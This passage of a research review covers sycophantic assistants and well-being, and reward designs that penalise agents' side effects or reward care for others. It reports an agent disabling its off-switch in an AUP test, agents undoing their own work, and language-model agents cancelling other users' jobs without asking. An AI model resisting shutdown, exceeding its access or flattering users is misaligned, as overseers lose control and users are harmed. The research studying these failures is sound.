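Users of the proposed mode would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what users ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it.

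Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The cheapest is a score for features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. A more expensive one is a model that predicts later outcomes from part of a conversation, much like a surrogate index. The most expensive is to follow people up over time and compare whole conversations by their results, such as how much regret they led to.

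### Evidence on dependence and well-being

The paper's evidence on dependence comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted a flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Both are warning signs, but one conversation is not enough to establish dependence.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to Anderson and colleagues, the participants' well-being did not improve. This suggests that advice can be popular without being good, though a lack of improvement does not show that the advice did harm. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications, so users do not follow all the advice they receive.

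*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. Flattering assistants consistently made people feel good in the moment but did not bring the later benefits that support from other people usually brings, such as a stronger connection to real relationships.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues. The kind of chatbot use they assigned made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

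*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links lasting AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced human contact. Among people who kept using a companion, however, heavier use at the start did not directly predict later well-being (estimated effect −0.02, plausible range −0.13 to 0.09). The evidence that flattery wins approval is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes people's lives worse over months.

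### Objections to a well-being mode

Some critics would leave training alone and change the product, for instance by rewriting the assistant's instructions. The GPT-4o episode partly supports them, since OpenAI says that new instructions removed much of the harm. Anderson and colleagues reply that instructions will keep conflicting with what a model learns from training that rewards approval. OpenAI later withdrew the update and restored the old model, which fits their view.

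A more serious objection is paternalism. An assistant that withholds agreement for a user's own good may end up scolding people, or may push them towards its developer's idea of a good life. To guard against this, the proposal lets users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and overrule the assistant. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

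These safeguards also weaken the mode. A user may choose the coach on Monday and switch it off on Thursday, when it says something unwelcome. This change in preference is called time inconsistency, and an instant override means the user's earlier choice does not bind them. Users could agree in advance to wait a day before a switch takes effect, although they would have less control when the coach was wrong. The mode also would not reach people who never opt in, who may include those who most enjoy flattery.

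It is also unclear who should define well-being. The paper uses the term broadly, to mean how well a person functions and how their life goes over the longer term, without committing to one philosophical theory. Training requires a more exact definition. If a user is thinking of leaving a secure job to care for a parent, a coach's advice may depend on whether it maximises income, life satisfaction or closeness to family. Anderson and colleagues would keep several objectives, let their weights depend on the user's chosen role and require providers to disclose what each mode optimises. Disclosure would let people see and dispute the choice of objectives, but it would not settle who should make that choice.

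Asking users later does not fully solve this, because the assistant may have changed their standards, as the recommender changed Bob's. Someone the coach has talked out of an ambition might report high satisfaction six months later.

Measurement is difficult even when everyone agrees on the definition. The paper suggests established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later. Many users will not answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. The effects may also be small. If they were no larger than the 0.06 standard deviations found for leaving Facebook, then by a standard rule of thumb a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect them reliably. A large provider could run a trial of that size to compare two versions of an assistant, but the result would not show which of a user's hundreds of conversations had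 helped.

Follow-ups would also collect sensitive facts about people's health and relationships. Anderson and colleagues answer that providers already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. They want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible, and would use them first for evaluation, then for training once validated. This order also matters because a well-being survey would lose some of its independence once it became a reward. In the counselling experiment, MindEval exposed the decline because the assistant was not being trained on it.

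## Making agents count side effects and other people's welfare

Designers cannot define and measure everything an agent might damage, so researchers have looked for ways to widen its objective without listing everything of value. Some methods penalise side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its objective does not count. Others reward the agent for leaving other people in a good position.

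### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

r − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the damage relative to that baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent told to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it will walk round a vase if the detour is short.

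The simplest choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This measure fails in a grid puzzle where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box down is quickest but traps it in a corner permanently. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. The agent ends up on the other side of the box after either move and cannot restore the exact starting position. Both moves therefore carry the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the quicker one. For the same reason, breaking a hundred vases carries no larger penalty than breaking one.

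Relative reachability counts how much the agent has put out of reach:

d = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 if the agent cannot get there. Suppose the puzzle has 100 states, and we ignore the number of steps between them. Pushing the box right puts 10 states out of reach, and pushing it into the corner puts 60 out of reach. If β is 10 and the penalty applies once, the penalties are 1 and 6, so the agent will take up to four extra steps that each reduce its reward by 1 to avoid the corner. In the experiments, this measure gave nearly perfect scores on the box puzzle, while the simpler one scored 0.

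In effect, the penalty counts lost options against an action, much as quasi-option value does in public planning. Calculating the penalty exactly means comparing every pair of states, which is practical only in very small worlds.

### Compared with what?

A side-effect penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline can also penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to its goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. The agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid being penalised for this.

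Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent keeps being penalised for it. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

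A badly chosen penalty did worse than no penalty on the sushi and vase tests. The agent scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test without a penalty, but 0 on both when it used discounted relative reachability with the wrong baseline, even after Krakovna and colleagues had searched for the best β.

The stepwise baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped it. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase, when it moves it, and gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline passed all three tests. Detecting delayed harm also requires simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. However, doing nothing is not always a sensible standard. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so an agent judged against that outcome would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the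 car.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample to the stepwise method. An agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty.

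They recommend comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But the same comparison gave the other agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. This kind of penalty encourages both actions because both bring the world closer to its default course.

### Keeping future tasks possible

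The 2020 method starts from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else later. It adds a bonus to the reward:

β × D × Σ F(i) × γⁿ

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, and n is the number of steps this would take. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1−γ before that, so 1−γ serves as the chance of an interruption at each step.

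This bonus alone brings back the sushi problem, because an agent that takes the dish can still do tasks that involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far, and replace n with the larger of the two agents' step counts. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the idle agent can never complete tasks that involve it, so those tasks add nothing to the bonus. If a task would take the real agent two steps and the idle one five, it counts as γ⁵, so the real agent gains nothing by making future tasks easier than they would have been.

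The table shows the average number of times per episode that agents took the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase in the way | One box | Two boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no idle agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

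The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, but the neural network handled it and reduced side effects from 3 to about 1 per episode. None of the tests included a rescued vase, so they do not show whether the agent would have undone its own work. In a deterministic environment, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which did lead an agent to undo its work when the baseline was a world where it had done nothing.

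### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent several auxiliary reward functions besides its real one. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted total it could earn under the i-th of these after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises

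R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 6 and 4 if it does nothing. A shortcut would break a machine and reduce the first value from 6 to 2. The change is 4 out of a total of 10, so the penalty is 0.4λ, or about 0.27 at the paper's usual setting of λ = 0.67.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent that expected its operators to switch it off could hide from them without penalty, because hiding improves its chances of achieving every goal.

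The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble anything people value. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough. They attribute this to very different goals depending on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor.

The method has two known failures. One is that an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task. The agent can't earn reward for any auxiliary goal after the episode ends, so finishing incurs a penalty of λ, which exceeds the reward of 1 for finishing.

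The simple version of AUP also fails to penalise delayed effects properly. In one test, the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose it has a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, this goal is worth 250. If it waits one step, the goal is worth 249, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is based on the difference, so it is 1 instead of 250, and the agent disabled the switch. Using a model to simulate continued inaction after each choice restores the full penalty.

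In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects and still complete its task.

A similar penalty works on more recent agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from other language models. This cut a Claude agent's ethical violations in one text game from 21.5 to about 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. Because those models scored each action directly for qualities such as harm and honesty, the result does not show that preserving options protects people.

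### Rewarding what the agent leaves for others

An agent that goes home with the only key to a workshop can still do everything it could do before, but nobody else can get in. Penalties based on the agent's own abilities can miss this harm. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead bases the reward on other people's prospects.

In their main model, the agent finishes its task before the others act. A value function V gives the return that somebody else can expect from the state the agent leaves behind, s′. The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so it works with a set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. It receives α₁ times its ordinary reward at every step, plus a bonus on the last step:

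γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The paper calls α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". The agent ignores everybody else when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and it ignores its own reward when α₁ = 0.

Two variants replace the average in the bonus. The worst-case version uses the lowest V(s′) that has a nonzero probability of being the true one. The no-harm version averages the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making somebody worse off but gains nothing for making them better off.

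In one of the paper's examples, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the others. Suppose three people are equally likely to want it next, and each loses 1 for every step they walk to get it. If we ignore the agent's own effort, the three versions each choose a different place.

| Where the agent leaves the doll | Returns of the three people | Average | Worst case | No-harm |
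|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | −6, −6, −2 | **−4.7** | −6 | **−4.7** |
| Near the first two people | −1, −1, −9 | **−3.7** | −9 | −7 |
| In the middle | −5, −5, −5 | −5 | **−5** | −5.7 |

The average version leaves the doll near the first two people, whose gain outweighs the third person's loss. The worst-case version puts it in the middle. The no-harm version doesn't move it. Not moving the doll scores −4.7 under both the average and no-harm rules because nobody's return has changed.

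The bonus can also give the agent a reason never to finish. Suppose the others' expected return is −30, α₁ and α₂ are both 1, and the agent gets a reward of −1 at each step. With γ = 0.9, finishing now gives a return of −1 − 0.9 × 30 = −28, while waiting forever gives −10. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish, because the total penalty for waiting then grows without limit. The example meets the other two conditions but uses discounting.

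### Sharing a key

The main experiments take place in a grid modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory to make a box. When the agents acted one after the other and α₂ was 0, the first agent left with the key. With a small positive α₂, it put the key back on its way out. With a larger α₂, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent. The agents' combined reward was highest at a middle value of α₂, because the largest favours reduced the first agent's reward by at least as much as they increased the second's.

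In another version, both agents act at the same time, and the first receives α₂ times the second's reward at every step.

| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent use the key first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so the first agent does this only if it cares more about the other's reward than its own. A tiny weight on the second agent's welfare therefore prevents almost all of the harm here.

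An agent that gives too much weight to one person's welfare can hurt someone else. In another example, the quickest way to an exit is through a garden, but walking through it costs the garden's owner 20. With a weight of 1 on the owner's welfare, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces a third person to take the long way too.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) applies the same approach to a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. The robot should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other people's food. One version needs only a list of things that others might want to do, and rewards the robot based on the probability that the next person can start their task. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and the weight on this reward, α₂, is 5, the robot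 will take up to five steps to clear a hob that the next student is certain to need.

All these versions need some estimate of what other people want. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) avoids this by having the agent estimate how well it would do in the other's place. In the paper's test, a robot shares a room with a cat, and either can injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, partly because injuring the cat removed the only danger in the room. The method works only for harms that both can suffer, so a robot that doesn't eat would not count throwing away the cat's dinner as a harm.

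### Sums, minimums and weighted orderings

Once an agent has estimated each person's return, it needs a welfare function to combine the estimates into one number. The sum treats a unit of return as equally valuable whoever receives it. The minimum counts only the worst-off person. The generalised Gini function lies between them. It gives the largest weight to the lowest return, the next largest to the second lowest, and so on. The table uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for two people.

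| Returns | Sum | Minimum | Weighted ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 2 | 15 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 9 and 5 | 14 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 6 and 6 | 12 | 6 | 6.0 |

Each function ranks a different row first. Measures of inequality are a poor substitute for any of these functions. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a decision that gives two people losses of 1 and 2 with one that gives them losses of 3 each. The ordinary Gini index of inequality ranks the second decision higher, although it is worse for both people. The weighted ordering never ranks a decision higher when it is worse for everyone, because all its weights are positive.

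### When the best action depends on the past

Weighted orderings cause a difficulty for sequential decisions, which Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, show with a simple example. An agent has one action left, which can give one unit to either of two people. So far, the first has received 10 and the second 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the possible results are

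- one more for the first person: (11, 2), worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 11 = 4.7
- one more for the second person: (10, 3), worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1.

The agent should therefore help the second person. If the totals so far were 2 and 10, it should help the first. The state is the same in both cases, so no policy that depends only on the state can be right in both.

Adding the totals to the state fixes this. The agent's reward at each step is then the increase in welfare, W(new totals) − W(old totals). At (10, 2), welfare is 4.4, so helping the second person earns 0.7 and helping the first earns 0.3. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, so the rewards add up to the final welfare minus the initial welfare. The Bellman equation applies again and ordinary planning works, but the problem is larger, because two totals that can each run from 0 to 100 multiply the number of states by about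 10,000. An agent that serves people with different discount factors needs a similar record of the past.

This maximises the expected welfare of people's final totals, although Siddique and colleagues say that it maximises the welfare of their expected totals. The two can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people gets 10 units. Their expected totals are (5, 5), which has a welfare of 5. But their final totals are always (10, 0) or (0, 10), and either has a welfare of 3. Giving each person 4 units for certain has a welfare of 4, so it is better than the coin toss by expected welfare but worse by the welfare of expected totals.

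The team used the method to adjust agents it had already trained to maximise a simple sum. A second network estimates how much each action will add to welfare, given the totals so far, and the system raises the probability of actions with higher estimates. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents produced more even populations than either the original agents or agents trained for fairness from the start.

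The results were weaker in a simulation with four crops. One original agent earned about 700, almost all from a single crop. The adjustment raised its total to 804, but its return from the least harvested crop rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. The same algorithm trained for fairness earned 483 in total and 52 from the least harvested crop. Adjusting the probabilities of an agent's choices may do little if the agent almost never makes the choices that fairness requires. Training for fairness was also unreliable, because the least harvested crop still earned almost nothing with two other algorithms.

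### One agent for each user

The agents in these studies serve several people at once, but people increasingly have their own agents, each with an objective that covers one user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when such agents share a resource. They compared a team of agents, one per user, to a single coordinator that serves everybody, using five recent language models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

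The table gives results for two of the models when team members could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the displaced patient, when the facts arrived over several calls.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
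|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for releasing code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often not read it yet. At the clinic, at least one agent had all the facts for 80 per cent of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in in these cases. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5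 teams did better without messages.

A narrow objective is therefore only part of the explanation. The coordinator also saw every request in one place, so it differed from the separate agents in what it knew as well as whom it served. Simple measures closed much of the gap. When the code agents knew the release manager's priorities and a team leader dropped the last item, teams reached 97 per cent, above the coordinator. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent across all scenarios, compared with 84 for the coordinator. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed bookings, while simply trying again fixed 46 per cent. However, when agents serve different users, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a leader or set such rules.

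### Whose welfare, and how much?

Some agents in the computing test cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run. The score was the total value of finished work, and runs with this interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. A welfare function that gave more weight to the worst-off user might rank the runs differently.

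Hall and colleagues set out conditions that any reasonable ranking of outcomes should meet, such as preferring an outcome that is better for everyone. These conditions imply that the ranking depends only on each person's costs, but they leave open how to combine those costs. One of their examples is an electricity grid that cannot take all the solar power its customers produce. Suppose two households can supply 7 and 3 kilowatts, and the grid can take 4. Minimising the total cut doesn't determine how to share it, because every way of filling the grid cuts 6 kilowatts. Making the largest cut as small as possible takes 3 from each household, so the smaller producer supplies nothing. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of what they supply lets each provide 2. People could reasonably call either of the last two rules fair.

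The units matter too. If one person's returns run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 10, a plain sum can give the first person ten times the influence. Alamdari and colleagues note that caring coefficients could correct for this but are hard to choose. Designers could also use the coefficients to favour some people unfairly, or set negative ones so that the agent deliberately harms others.

Somebody also has to decide whose welfare the agent should count. Suppose the reading service could replace the articles that spread rumours about a neighbour with articles that get 1.5 clicks a day instead of 2, and that the rumours reduce the neighbour's welfare by 1 unit a day. The service would make the change only if its designers counted the neighbour's welfare and weighted each unit at more than half a click. The neighbour and the service's owners would probably disagree about that weight.
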